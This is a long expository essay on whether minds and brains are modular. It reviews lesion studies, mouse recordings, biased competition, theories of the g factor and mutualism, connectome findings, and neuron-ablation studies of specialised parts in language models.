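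The patients had no localiser scans either. The researchers used maps from healthy volunteers and weighted each damaged voxel by the proportion of volunteers who had shown a response there. A 10-cubic-centimetre lesion where 60% of the volunteers showed a multiple-demand response and 10% a language response would count as 6 cubic centimetres of multiple-demand damage and 1 of language damage.

Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network lost more fluid intelligence (a correlation of −0.304), while damage to the language network made no detectable difference (0.043). The results were much the same when the analysis included only the 44 patients with frontal lesions. For verbal fluency, tested by asking for as many words as possible beginning with F, A or S, language damage predicted worse scores (−0.275) and multiple-demand damage did not (0.171). Lesion size alone can't explain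 this double dissociation between the two networks, because the damage was of similar kinds in neighbouring places.

A correlation of −0.304 accounts for only about 9% of the variation between patients. Some of the weakness must come from the method, because maps of other people's brains show only roughly where a given patient's networks were. The result for language has a bigger problem, which is that the study excluded anyone with an obvious language disorder, so it could not show what happens to fluid intelligence when the language network is badly damaged. Varley's three men help to fill this gap, at least for arithmetic.

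The parietal part of the network is also in doubt. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) linked general ability in 241 patients to frontal and parietal areas and to the nerve fibres that connect regions. But *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, which compared 227 patients with 165 healthy people on a well-known puzzle test, found impaired performance only after frontal damage, with greater impairment when the damage was on the right. It dismisses most of the earlier lesion studies as small and inconclusive. Both papers link the frontal lobes to intelligence, and both found that damage to some areas impairs it much more than damage to others.

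They also measure only part of what people mean by intelligence. Some patients solve puzzles well but cannot organise a morning's errands. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) reports that loss of fluid intelligence predicts deficits on several classic tests of frontal function, but that earlier work had found it did not predict deficits on a more lifelike task. The multiple-demand network seems to be one general-purpose part among others that matter for everyday competence.

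### One region, many jobs

In *Neural reuse* (2010), however, the psychologist Michael Anderson argued that the brain mostly builds new abilities by using existing regions in new combinations. He reviewed almost 1,500 imaging experiments in eleven domains, such as language, vision, emotion, reasoning and the control of movement. A typical region of cortex was active in nine of the eleven. Broca's area, the classic language area of the left frontal lobe, was also active when people prepared, recognised or imitated movements.

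Anderson's theory predicts that an ability that evolved late should use more scattered brain regions, because it had more existing regions to draw on and the useful ones could be anywhere. A simple modular theory does not make this prediction. As he had expected, he found that language used more scattered regions than vision and attention.

On this view, brain regions have stable functions, but no region serves only one ability. Abilities differ mostly in which regions work together.

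The averaging objection applies here, because Anderson counted activity in large regions and combined results from different people. Broca's area, as older studies drew it, contains both language areas and parts of the multiple-demand network. A study of sentences and a study of movements could both report activity "in Broca's area" even if the active tissue did not overlap at all. So the nine-out-of-eleven figure overstates how much the same tissue does.

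Some of the overlap is real, since the multiple-demand network takes part in many tasks even in maps of single brains. Language localisers are also biased towards specialisation. They pick out voxels that respond more to sentences than to nonsense, so they are bound to find the most language-specific tissue and leave out the rest of the cortex. Parts of the cortex seem to be quite specialised and other parts widely shared. Which of these is typical depends a good deal on how finely one divides the cortex.

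### A decision recorded across the mouse brain

A single voxel contains a huge number of neurons. Electrodes can pick out individual cells, but until recently researchers could record from only a few regions at once, and they chose the ones where they expected to find something.

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of research groups in Europe and the United States, placed its electrodes on a grid instead. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 139 mice and 279 brain areas. It counts 621,733 neurons, but some of these may be mixed signals from several cells. Strict checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, and the main analyses covered 201 regions.

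On each trial, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre, earning a drop of water for a correct response. The patch was sometimes very faint and sometimes missing. One side was correct on 80% of trials for a while, then the more likely side switched without warning. Mice could therefore do better than chance even when there was no patch, and they were correct on 58.7% of those trials.

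The side of the stimulus and the mouse's choice usually agree, so a neuron that tracks one will seem to track the other. To separate them, the researchers compared trials that differed only in the choice. In the tenth of a second before the mouse began to turn the wheel, about 4% of neurons fired differently depending on the direction of the turn. In the tenth of a second after the stimulus appeared, only 0.5% fired differently depending on which side it was on.

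The researchers found the choice neurons in the cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. Some of the strongest signals were in the midbrain and hindbrain, and many areas of the cortex had weaker ones. Movement signals were even more widespread, and the researchers could read the wheel's speed from activity in 163 of the 201 regions. Reward signals appeared nearly everywhere, although much of that activity may have come from licking.

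Vision still looked like a sequence of specialised stages. The response came after about 34 milliseconds in the visual part of the thalamus and 42 in the primary visual cortex. It reached the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 to 120 milliseconds and built up there gradually instead of fading.

Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems serves a given behaviour. That is too strong if "serves" means "is needed for", because a region can carry information about a decision without helping to make it. The researchers acknowledge that some of the activity may consist of copies of the movement command, and they cite earlier experiments in which silencing a region with decision signals hardly changed behaviour. The recordings do rule out a brain in which information about the coming choice stays inside one part.

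In *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024) examine more directly how decisions are made. They trained mice to report a change in an ambiguous moving image. After training, small groups of neurons in most brain areas added up the evidence over time, in parallel, and these groups drove the activity that prepared the movement. The weighing of evidence was therefore spread across the brain, at least in trained animals.

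Other signals are more localised. In *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice* (Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2024), mice judged the pitch of a tone while the reward for each answer changed. Signals about the sound were specific to the auditory cortex, and those about the choice were specific to one motor area. The sound signals were the same whichever answer brought the larger reward.

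This last result is the closest the mouse work comes to a test of encapsulation. The mouse knew which answer was better rewarded, but this knowledge apparently did not affect its auditory cortex. In the visual task, by contrast, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, found signals across the brain, including in early visual areas, about which side the stimulus was currently more likely to appear on. We evidently cannot infer from a region's specialisation what information it can receive.

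### Two objects and one neuron

Each neuron in the visual system responds to one part of the scene, called its receptive field. In the later stages of vision these fields are large enough to contain several objects, but a neuron has only one firing rate at a time, so the objects compete to determine it.

In 1985, Moran and Desimone recorded from neurons in monkeys and placed two stimuli inside one neuron's receptive field. One was effective, meaning that it made the neuron fire strongly on its own, and the other was ineffective. The stimuli stayed the same while the monkey attended to one and ignored the other. The neuron fired strongly when the monkey attended to the effective stimulus. When the monkey attended to the ineffective one, the firing dropped sharply, as though the effective stimulus had almost gone. Attention made little difference if the ineffective stimulus lay outside the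 receptive field.

Later recordings by Reynolds, Chelazzi and Desimone (1999) showed that, without attention, a neuron's response to a pair of stimuli lies between its responses to each one alone, roughly as a weighted average. Suppose a neuron fires 40 times a second for a red bar and 10 times for a green one. With equal weights, it fires 25 times a second for the pair, rather than the sum of 50. If attention triples the weight of the attended bar, the neuron fires at (3 × 40 + 10)/4 = 32.5 when the monkey attends to red and at (40 + 3 × 10)/4 = 17.5 when it attends to green.

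The green bar excites this neuron when shown alone, but adding it to the red bar lowers the neuron's response. This is competition in the strict sense, and it is hard to explain if each object has its own channel.

Robert Desimone and John Duncan based their 1995 theory of biased competition on such recordings. In this theory, objects compete for a response throughout the visual system, and signals from elsewhere bias the competition towards whatever the current task requires. Chelazzi and colleagues (1993) observed this process in an experiment where a monkey saw a picture, remembered it, and then had to look at the same picture when it appeared beside another. At first the neurons responded in the same way whichever picture was the target. After about 200 milliseconds, before the monkey moved its eyes, the response to the non-target picture died away.

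*Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* suggests a link with the multiple-demand network. People with lower fluid intelligence make more errors as a task acquires more rules, and even rules they know don't currently apply can cause errors. The network may be needed to select the right operation when many others are available. If so, it is a plausible source of the bias, but its activity during hard tasks doesn't show that it is the source.

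Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland's Stroop model works on the same principle, with an instruction that favours one of two pathways. In the model, interference depends on the strength of the pathways as well as on which signal arrives first. This explains why Glaser and Glaser (1982) found that showing a colour up to 400 milliseconds before a word didn't slow reading. If words interfered with colour naming only because people read so quickly, the colour's head start should have made it interfere with reading. The result is a good reason to prefer the model to a simple race between the two signals.

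The recordings are more direct evidence about the brain than any model, but the competition they show is quite local, between stimuli for the response of neurons in visual areas. A weighted average is a compromise, like the result of the two-unit choice network with weak inhibition. A circuit could produce it by dividing each signal by the total, without needing two stable states with a winner in each.

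### Two movements prepared at once

Paul Cisek extended the idea of competition from perception to action. He proposed in 2007 that the brain begins to prepare several possible movements at the same time, and that deciding consists of one of them winning. In a traditional account, the brain perceives the scene, decides what to do and only then plans the movement.

He and John Kalaska published the main experiment behind this in 2005. A monkey saw a red and a blue target on opposite sides of a screen. The targets disappeared, and the monkey had to remember them until a colour in the centre signalled which one to reach for. Before that colour appeared, neurons in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, were active for both directions. Once it appeared, the activity for the correct direction rose and the activity for the other fell.

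If decisions always came before planning, the premotor cortex should not have shown activity for either movement until the monkey knew where to reach. The early activity for both is therefore evidence against the three-stage account. But this activity was averaged over many trials, so the monkey may have planned only one movement at a time. If it planned to reach left on half the trials and right on the other half, and changed its plan when it had guessed wrong, the average would also show activity for both.

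In 2018, Dekleva, Kording and Miller tested whether the brain prepares two movements side by side. They recorded many premotor neurons at once, which let them read the plan on a single trial, and found one plan at a time. This counts against side-by-side preparation, at least in this area and this kind of task. Competition could still take place earlier, between options that are not yet movements, or through rapid alternation between plans. At present there is much better evidence that objects compete for visual neurons than that complete plans compete for control of the arm.

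### Do whole networks compete?

The equilibrium view can describe a whole mind only if language, arithmetic and social reasoning compete with one another. Competition within the visual cortex is weak evidence that they do. Researchers can check by studying lesions, because if two networks compete, damage to one should improve the other's performance.

The patients show no clear sign of this. In Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues' study, the correlation between language damage and fluid intelligence was almost exactly zero, which suggests neither help nor hindrance. Patients with more multiple-demand damage did slightly better on verbal fluency after the researchers adjusted the scores for fluid intelligence, but the correlation of 0.171 was not statistically significant, and the adjustment could have produced it. Suppose two patients each think of 30 words, but one has lost fluid intelligence,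 so the adjustment predicts only 25 words for her. She counts as five words better than expected, although she is no more fluent than the other patient.

Scans show some networks becoming less active while others work, as the neighbours of the language network did when people read sentences. One network may be suppressing another, but it is at least as likely that the activity dropped because the comparison task was harder. Made-up words take more effort to read than sentences, so a network that responds to effort would be less active during the sentences even if the language network had no influence on it.

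Lasting brain damage gives only weak evidence on this question, because the brain has years to adjust and nobody has scores from before the injury. Magnetic pulses through the skull can briefly disturb a patch of cortex in a healthy person, who can then do the same puzzles with and without the disturbance. If people did better at one network's tasks while another network was disabled, that would be good evidence that the networks compete. But the pulses reach only areas near the surface, and each of these networks is spread over several lobes.

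## Why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others

People with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at puzzles. If abilities such as language and reasoning grew at each other's expense, they would tend to be worse. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern now called the positive manifold. He later explained it with a general factor, g. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022) write in *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”* that the basic idea went unchallenged for almost a century.

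The differences between people also last. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory and general intelligence* (Metzen, Stammen and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which people's scores at age 11 correlated 0.63 with their scores at 77.

### Extracting a general factor

In the simplest model, a person's score on a test is their g multiplied by a number called the test's loading, plus a part specific to that test. Once all the tests are on the same scale, the correlation between any two should equal the product of their loadings.

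Suppose a vocabulary test correlates 0.56 with a reasoning test and 0.48 with a memory test, and the reasoning and memory tests correlate 0.42 with each other. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for reasoning and 0.6 for memory fit these figures exactly, because each correlation is the product of the two tests' loadings. The square of a loading is the share of that test's variance (the spread in people's scores) that g accounts for. The shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, so g accounts for about half the variance overall. Three tests are too few to check the model, because three loadings can match almost any three positive correlations. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, so the model may not fit them all.

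Even a good fit doesn't identify a cause, because the calculation uses only the correlations. People with long arms tend to have long legs and big feet, so the same method would extract a "general size factor" from a tailor's measurements, but nobody would conclude that a single organ controls body size. A general factor is bound to appear whenever all the correlations are positive, because every test then contributes positively to the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance.

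The general factor, g, also describes differences between people, not how any one mind works. It would not exist in a population of people with identical abilities, even if they all reasoned very well.

### Explanations that need no general reasoner

Spearman thought g was a real property of a person that affects all their scores. The psychologist David Geary has suggested that it has a biological basis in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. If he is right, the parts of a mind could be completely separate and their performance could still rise and fall together, just as a weak power supply dims every lamp in a house. So even if g has a single cause, that cause need not be a part of the mind that does general-purpose reasoning. *Mitochondrial Functioning ≠ General Intelligence* objects that g can emerge from a network of interacting processes without any single factor causing it.

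Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, showed in 1916 that the correlations don't require a common cause. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent and equally important processes. A vocabulary test uses 64 of them, chosen at random, and a memory test uses 36. On average they share 64% of 36, or about 23. The expected correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of 64 × 36, or 23/48 = 0.48, the same as in the earlier example with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6. In general, a test that uses a share p of the processes behaves as if it had a loading of √p on a general factor, even though this model has no such factor.

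*Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* develops a modern theory related to this idea, in which brain regions form temporary coalitions for each task and the coalitions overlap heavily. It also points out that tests requiring similar mental operations form clusters within the positive manifold. These clusters relate differently to people's social backgrounds, and a single g score hides these differences.

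Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's 2016 process overlap theory gives a larger role to a limited set of shared processes. Most tests need executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, as well as skills specific to the test. The executive processes act as a bottleneck, since a large vocabulary won't help someone who has lost track of the question. Suppose each problem needs an executive step and a specialised step, and both must succeed. Two people each succeed at the specialised step 90% of the time, but one succeeds at the executive step 90% of the time and the other only 50%. They will solve 81% and 45% of the problems, and the same gap will appear whether the problems involve words or shapes. The multiple-demand network may well supply some of these executive processes, since damage to it lowers fluid intelligence.

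### Abilities that help each other grow

Han van der Maas and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2006, called mutualism. Abilities correlate because each one helps others to develop. Language helps children to think, for instance, and thinking helps them to learn language. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that the model borrows its mathematics from ecology, where similar equations describe species that benefit each other. The growth of ability i is

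rate of change of xᵢ = aᵢ xᵢ (1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ xᵢ (Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ)/Kᵢ

where xᵢ is the current level of the ability, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone. Mᵢⱼ is the coupling, or how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. If xᵢ is not zero, dividing by aᵢxᵢ and multiplying by Kᵢ gives

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ

or x = K + Mx for all the abilities at once. Each ability settles at its own limit plus the weighted sum of the others.

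If a person's limits are 10 for vocabulary and 6 for reasoning, and the coupling is 0.3 in both directions, vocabulary settles near 13.0 and reasoning near 9.9. This is because 10 + 0.3 × 9.9 is about 13.0 and 6 + 0.3 × 13.0 is 9.9. Both abilities approach these values from any starting levels above zero. With a coupling of 1 or more, they would raise each other and keep rising forever.

Now take four people, one with each combination of high and low limits:

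| Limit for vocabulary | Limit for reasoning | Final vocabulary | Final reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 6 | 13.0 | 9.9 |
| 6 | 10 | 9.9 | 13.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

The limits are uncorrelated, so knowing someone's limit for vocabulary doesn't help predict their limit for reasoning, but the final abilities correlate at 0.55. In general, if the limits are independent and vary equally, the correlation is 2c/(1 + c²), where c is the coupling. A factor analysis of many such abilities would find a general factor, g, although the model contains no general ability and no common cause.

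This is an explicit equilibrium model, but its processes help each other instead of competing, and they take years of development to reach equilibrium. Without reasoning, vocabulary would settle at 10 instead of 13.0. If the coupling were −0.3, so that each ability held the other back, their correlation would be −0.55. The positive manifold is therefore evidence against the idea that whole abilities mainly compete as they develop, unless a strong common cause masks the effect of competition.

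Mutualism also does not settle whether the adult mind is modular. Vocabulary could help reasoning develop for years, and the two could still work largely independently during a test.

### Do the abilities really help each other?

All four explanations can account for positive correlations, so correlations alone won't separate them. They differ more in what should happen if practice improves just one ability:

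| Explanation | Why scores correlate | What happens to other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | One cause affects them all | They stay the same |
| Thomson | Tests use some of the same small processes | They improve if they use the processes that improved |
| Kovacs and Conway | Tests share executive processes | They improve if an executive process improved |
| Van der Maas and colleagues | Abilities help each other grow | They gradually improve too |

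The main evidence so far comes from observational studies that follow people over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) studied 785 people aged 14 to 25. Those with better vocabularies later gained more in reasoning, and those with better reasoning later gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism fitted the data better than a g-factor model or investment theory, in which reasoning helps people acquire knowledge but that knowledge doesn't improve their reasoning.

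*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* repeated the analysis with 227 children aged 6 to 8 and found the same pattern. The coupling was stronger than in the adolescents, as Kievit and colleagues had predicted. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* tested children, some with a language disorder, three times between the ages of 7 and 13, using a puzzle in which they arranged blocks to match a design. The estimated couplings were positive in both directions and ranged from 0.13 to 0.28.

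These results are fairly consistent, but none of the studies changed one ability to see what happened to the other. If a school concentrates on vocabulary one year and problem-solving the next, its pupils will have good vocabularies and then gain in reasoning, even if neither ability helps the other. The studies also cover only two of the many abilities in the positive manifold.

How one ability would help another is also "poorly understood", according to the study of young children, which suggests that verbal skill may help children break an abstract puzzle into rules. The help may also come from outside the mind. For example, a child who reads well may end up in a more demanding class, which then improves her reasoning.

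A harder objection is that practising one skill, such as chess or the piano, seldom improves unrelated abilities. Defenders of mutualism can reply that the model doesn't need every ability to help every other. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* notes that the influences can be few, weak and one-way. In the example above, raising the limit for reasoning by 1 point raises vocabulary by only 0.33. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because defenders can always say that a failed training study picked two abilities with no link between them.

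Taken literally, the equation also predicts that if a person loses one ability to brain damage, any ability it supported will fall back towards its own limit. But Varley and colleagues' three patients could still do arithmetic after losing most of their grammar. Perhaps abilities need each other's help to develop but can last without it afterwards.

### Does g come from the wiring of the whole brain?

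In *Network Neuroscience Theory of Human Intelligence* (2017), the psychologist Aron Barbey attributes g to the brain's small-world structure and its ability to reorganise its networks for different tasks. A small-world network has tight clusters, like a modular system, plus enough links between them to keep the paths between most regions short. If Barbey is right, general intelligence depends on how well specialised parts work together and doesn't require any part to be general.

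Ramsey Wilcox, Barbey and colleagues tested the theory in *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026), using data on 831 healthy young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain scans and test results. One type of scan traced the nerve fibres between brain regions, and another, fMRI, recorded activity while the participants rested. The researchers combined the two kinds of scan to estimate how well each connection could carry information (Petrova, *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence*, 2026).

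They then tried to predict each person's g from these connections. Models that used the whole brain predicted g better than models limited to one network, and all twelve networks contained connections that helped with the prediction. Among these, the weaker connections tended to run over longer distances. People with higher g also had more small-world structure and higher modal control, a measure of how well certain regions can push the brain into states that are hard to reach. According to the University of Notre Dame, the link between g and these whole-system properties also held in a separate sample of 145 adults.

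The Debrief's *New Study Reveals Intelligence Doesn't Come From One Part of the Brain* reports that g accounted for nearly 59% of the variance in cognitive performance in the study. This figure reflects how strongly scores on the mental tests correlated, not how accurately brain scans predicted g. Scans usually predict g much less well. For example, resting scans of 884 people from the same project predicted about 20% of the variance in g.

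A successful prediction wouldn't show that the wiring causes the differences, either. Wilcox himself calls the analyses correlational in Our Narratives' *Ramsey Wilcox*. Years of demanding mental work might change the wiring, or good health might improve both wiring and test scores. A whole-brain model also uses more information than a model of one network, so it could predict better even if a single network caused most of the differences, as long as that network affected activity in the others. Lesion studies are better evidence on this point, and they suggest that some areas matter much more than others.

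Other large studies cast doubt on the small-world result in particular. Metzen and colleagues analysed four samples, including one from the Human Connectome Project, with more than 2,000 people in total. g did not correlate significantly in any sample with small-world structure or with global efficiency, which is higher when paths between regions are shorter. *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study* (Petrova, 2026) describes similar results from Fiona Molloy, Chandra Sripada and colleagues, who studied 5,937 children and 847 adults. None of their nine whole-brain measures usefully predicted general ability. Measures of how individual regions connected did predict it, and a model that used all 87,000-plus connections was the most accurate.

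The studies may disagree because they used different scans. Metzen's and Molloy's teams used scans of resting activity alone, whereas Wilcox and colleagues also used scans of the nerve fibres. *General cognitive function and the brain’s structural connectome*, a preprint covering nearly 39,000 people, found positive associations between g and whole-brain measures of those fibres. The strongest were around 0.3, or roughly 9% of the variance.

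Even so, higher efficiency doesn't necessarily mean a better layout. Efficiency measures treat a stronger connection as a shorter path, so doubling the strength of every connection doubles the network's efficiency without changing its layout. *Structural and dynamic functional controllability* reports that the control measures overlap too much for researchers to link each one to a distinct kind of intelligence. For now, there is better evidence that g involves connections across much of the brain than that it comes from one global property such as small-worldness.

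### A general factor across AI models

The same statistical methods work on AI models, with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in place of mental tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an early attempt, analysed 29 models and found three correlated factors, for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling.

Later studies found a stronger general factor. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that it accounted for 65.6% of the variance on 12 tests. A weaker additional factor covered knowledge, reading and writing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) tested 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance.

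The highest figure, 90%, comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), but it is based on only 19 models and five benchmarks. The same paper found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding benchmark and a hard test of general knowledge. Some of its correlations used as few as five models, so neither number is very reliable.

Language models differ enormously in scale, and larger models trained on more data tend to do better at nearly everything. This could make scores on different tests correlate across models, so the correlations alone don't show that models have a general ability, or that it is more dominant in them than in people. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies for a similar reason, because both increase with age. Metzen and colleagues removed the effects of age and sex from people's test scores before calculating g. A comparable analysis of language models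 would remove the effects of model size and training.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the comprehension factor in the 29-model study correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters (its adjustable numbers). Model size could therefore account for about half the variance in that factor.

Differences in size could produce a general factor even among perfectly modular models. For example, a set of models could each have one half for computer code and the other for history, with no connections between them. Each half's skill would depend partly on the size of the whole model and partly on its own luck in training. If size contributed four times as much variance as luck, the two skills would have a correlation of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 across the models. Among models of the same size, they wouldn't correlate at all.

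Shared training data has the same effect. Developers often improve their data on many subjects at once, and many models are modified versions of the same original, so they inherit its strengths and weaknesses. This is partly why Ilić and Gignac ask whether their factor reflects intelligence, meaning how well a model handles new problems, or achievement, meaning what it has learned from its training.

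Comparing models of equal size with similar training data would remove much of the ambiguity about why their test scores correlate, though any remaining correlation could still have any of the causes proposed for people. Damaging one part of a single model and then testing all its abilities tells us more about its internal organisation, because the model's original size and training are the same in every test.

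## Whether language models develop specialised parts

Han and colleagues tested how damage to small parts of six language models affected their performance on 46 tasks. The models had between 24 and 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language (8), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). The researchers chose these four domains to match separate networks in the human brain.

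Earlier researchers had looked for parts in much smaller networks. Csordás and colleagues searched for the weights that each task needs, while Filan, Hod and colleagues sorted neurons into clusters.

### Finding the neurons behind an answer

Each task in the experiment consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail that changes the correct answer. For example, "The keys on the table" needs "are", but "The key on the table" needs "is". In an arithmetic task, 86 + 15 becomes 86 + 16. In a social task, Ali either wins or loses a competition, and the model has to predict how he feels. Han and colleagues used only pairs where the model got both prompts right, and only tasks where it did so for at least 60% of the pairs. Guessing would get both prompts right for about 25% of the pairs.

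The direct way to find out whether a neuron matters is to give it the activity it has on the other prompt and see whether the answer changes. But the models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons, and each neuron would need its own run. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once:

score of a neuron = (activity on the original prompt − activity on the alternative prompt) × gradient

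The model's preference for the original answer is the difference between its scores for the two answers, such as "are" and "is". The gradient is the rate at which this preference changes when the neuron's activity changes slightly.

A neuron scores highly only if its activity differs between "key" and "keys" and later parts of the network use its signal. Suppose a neuron's activity is 2.0 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and its gradient is 0.4. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. Another neuron with the same difference in activity would score 0 if nothing later in the network used its signal, because its gradient would be 0.

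The method assumes that a neuron's effect is proportional to the size of the change. If the first neuron's effect levelled off after a change of 0.5, its true effect would be only 0.2. The scores are therefore useful for choosing which neurons to test properly.

### How much related tasks share

For each task, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the prompt pairs and listed the top 0.1% of neurons. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

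These percentages are easier to interpret as shares of one task's top neurons. If two tasks have 1,000 top neurons each and share 229, they have 1,771 distinct neurons between them, and 229/1,771 is 12.9%. So two tasks share roughly 23% of their top neurons if they are in the same domain and roughly 6% if they are in different domains, compared with about 0.1% for random lists.

Even related tasks therefore mostly use different top neurons. Each task has some neurons of its own and shares more of the rest with related tasks than with unrelated ones, so the neurons do not divide into four separate blocks, one for each domain. Most of the top neurons for the different domains are in the same middle and later layers, although the language tasks also use some in the early layers.

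To test whether the neurons matter, the researchers ablated one task's top neurons while the model did a different task. They ablated each neuron by giving it the activity it would have had on an alternative prompt, such as 86 plus 16 when the model was adding 86 and 15. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

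| Domain | Overlap with tasks in the same domain | Overlap with tasks in other domains | Loss on tasks in the same domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, because its 20 tasks supply about two-thirds of the same-domain comparisons. If the four domains counted equally, the losses would be about 19 and 2.4 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Its neurons overlapped significantly more within the domain, but its two ablation losses did not differ significantly.

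All six models showed the same general pattern. The results also show little sign of a general-purpose part like the brain's multiple-demand network, since ablating the top neurons for formal reasoning hardly affected the other domains.

### How the choice of method affects the result

No natural boundary separates the neurons that a task uses from those it doesn't. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with longer and shorter lists:

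| Share of neurons on each list | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Longer lists overlap more by chance, but this explains only a little of the change. Two random lists of 5% would overlap by about 2.6%, well below the 10.2% the researchers found across domains. When they ablated the top 5% of neurons in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell by 43 points within domains and by nearly 17 across them. So the most influential neurons are quite specialised, and a much larger group of less influential neurons is widely shared. The term "modular" fits the first group better.

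The results also depend on the ablation method. Giving neurons their activity from the alternative prompt pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. It also leaves unchanged any activity that is the same in both prompts. For example, a neuron that helps the model read the word "equals" may have the same activity in both, so swapping its activity would have no effect, even if the model needed that neuron to do the sum.

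Han and colleagues checked this in Qwen2.5-32B by setting the neurons to zero or to their average activity instead. The loss within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 6.2 with zeros and 8.0 with averages. For physical reasoning, it shrank from 14.9 points to 3.7 and 1.8. But either method lowered performance in the other domains by no more than 0.7 points, so the separation between domains remained. The model could evidently still do most physical tasks without the neurons most important for a related one.

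A model could lose its language neurons and still answer questions written in English. One likely reason is that the researchers calculated the scores at the last position before the answer, so neurons that work earlier, while the model reads the question, could easily be missing from the lists. The "language neurons" are therefore better described as neurons for choosing a suitable next word than as everything the model uses to understand language.

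### Do the groups reflect ability or wording?

Tasks in one domain often use similar words, and seven of the nine physical tasks share a template with two worked examples. The neurons used for the physical tasks may overlap because the prompts look alike, whether or not the model does any physical reasoning.

Han and colleagues addressed this by testing GPT-2, a much older model with only 124 million parameters. It got both prompts right for 77% of the language pairs, but for only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs. The three reasoning scores are below chance because the model usually gave the same answer to both prompts. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. Without the language tasks, neuron overlap within domains was 1.57 times the overlap across them, and the difference was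 only borderline significant.

This is good evidence that similar wording alone does not produce the pattern. It's less clear that the pattern depends on ability, because GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size, age and training. If a model gives the same answer to both prompts, its scores for that task may be mostly noise.

The researchers also tried to recover the four domains from the text of the prompts. They scored how well each grouping matched the domains, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Groups based on shared neurons scored 0.78, while the best of four measures of similar wording or meaning scored 0.39. In a separate analysis, belonging to the same domain still predicted shared neurons after they controlled for prompt similarity. However, they set the number of groups to four in advance, so finding four groups is not evidence that there are four domains.

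Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. They assigned each to the brain network it seemed likely to engage. This weakens the claim that the groups in the models mirror those in people, but it doesn't affect the finding that the tasks form groups in the models.

### Sums in digits and sums in words

Comparing prompts can't rule out that tasks share neurons because their answers are similar, since the prompts don't include the answers. Arithmetic tasks, for example, might share neurons for producing numbers. Kisako and colleagues designed ten tasks that help to separate this explanation from others. They tested five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the model calculates 2 * 1 + 3. In another, it does the same sort of calculation in words and answers "five". A third gives an expression in symbols but asks the model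 only to spell it out.

The researchers looked for whole circuits, which include attention heads as well as neurons. The circuits for calculating in symbols and in words were relatively similar. There was less similarity between the circuits for calculating an expression and for writing it out in words, even though the model read the same symbols in both tasks. The task therefore affected the circuits more than the form of the input or output did.

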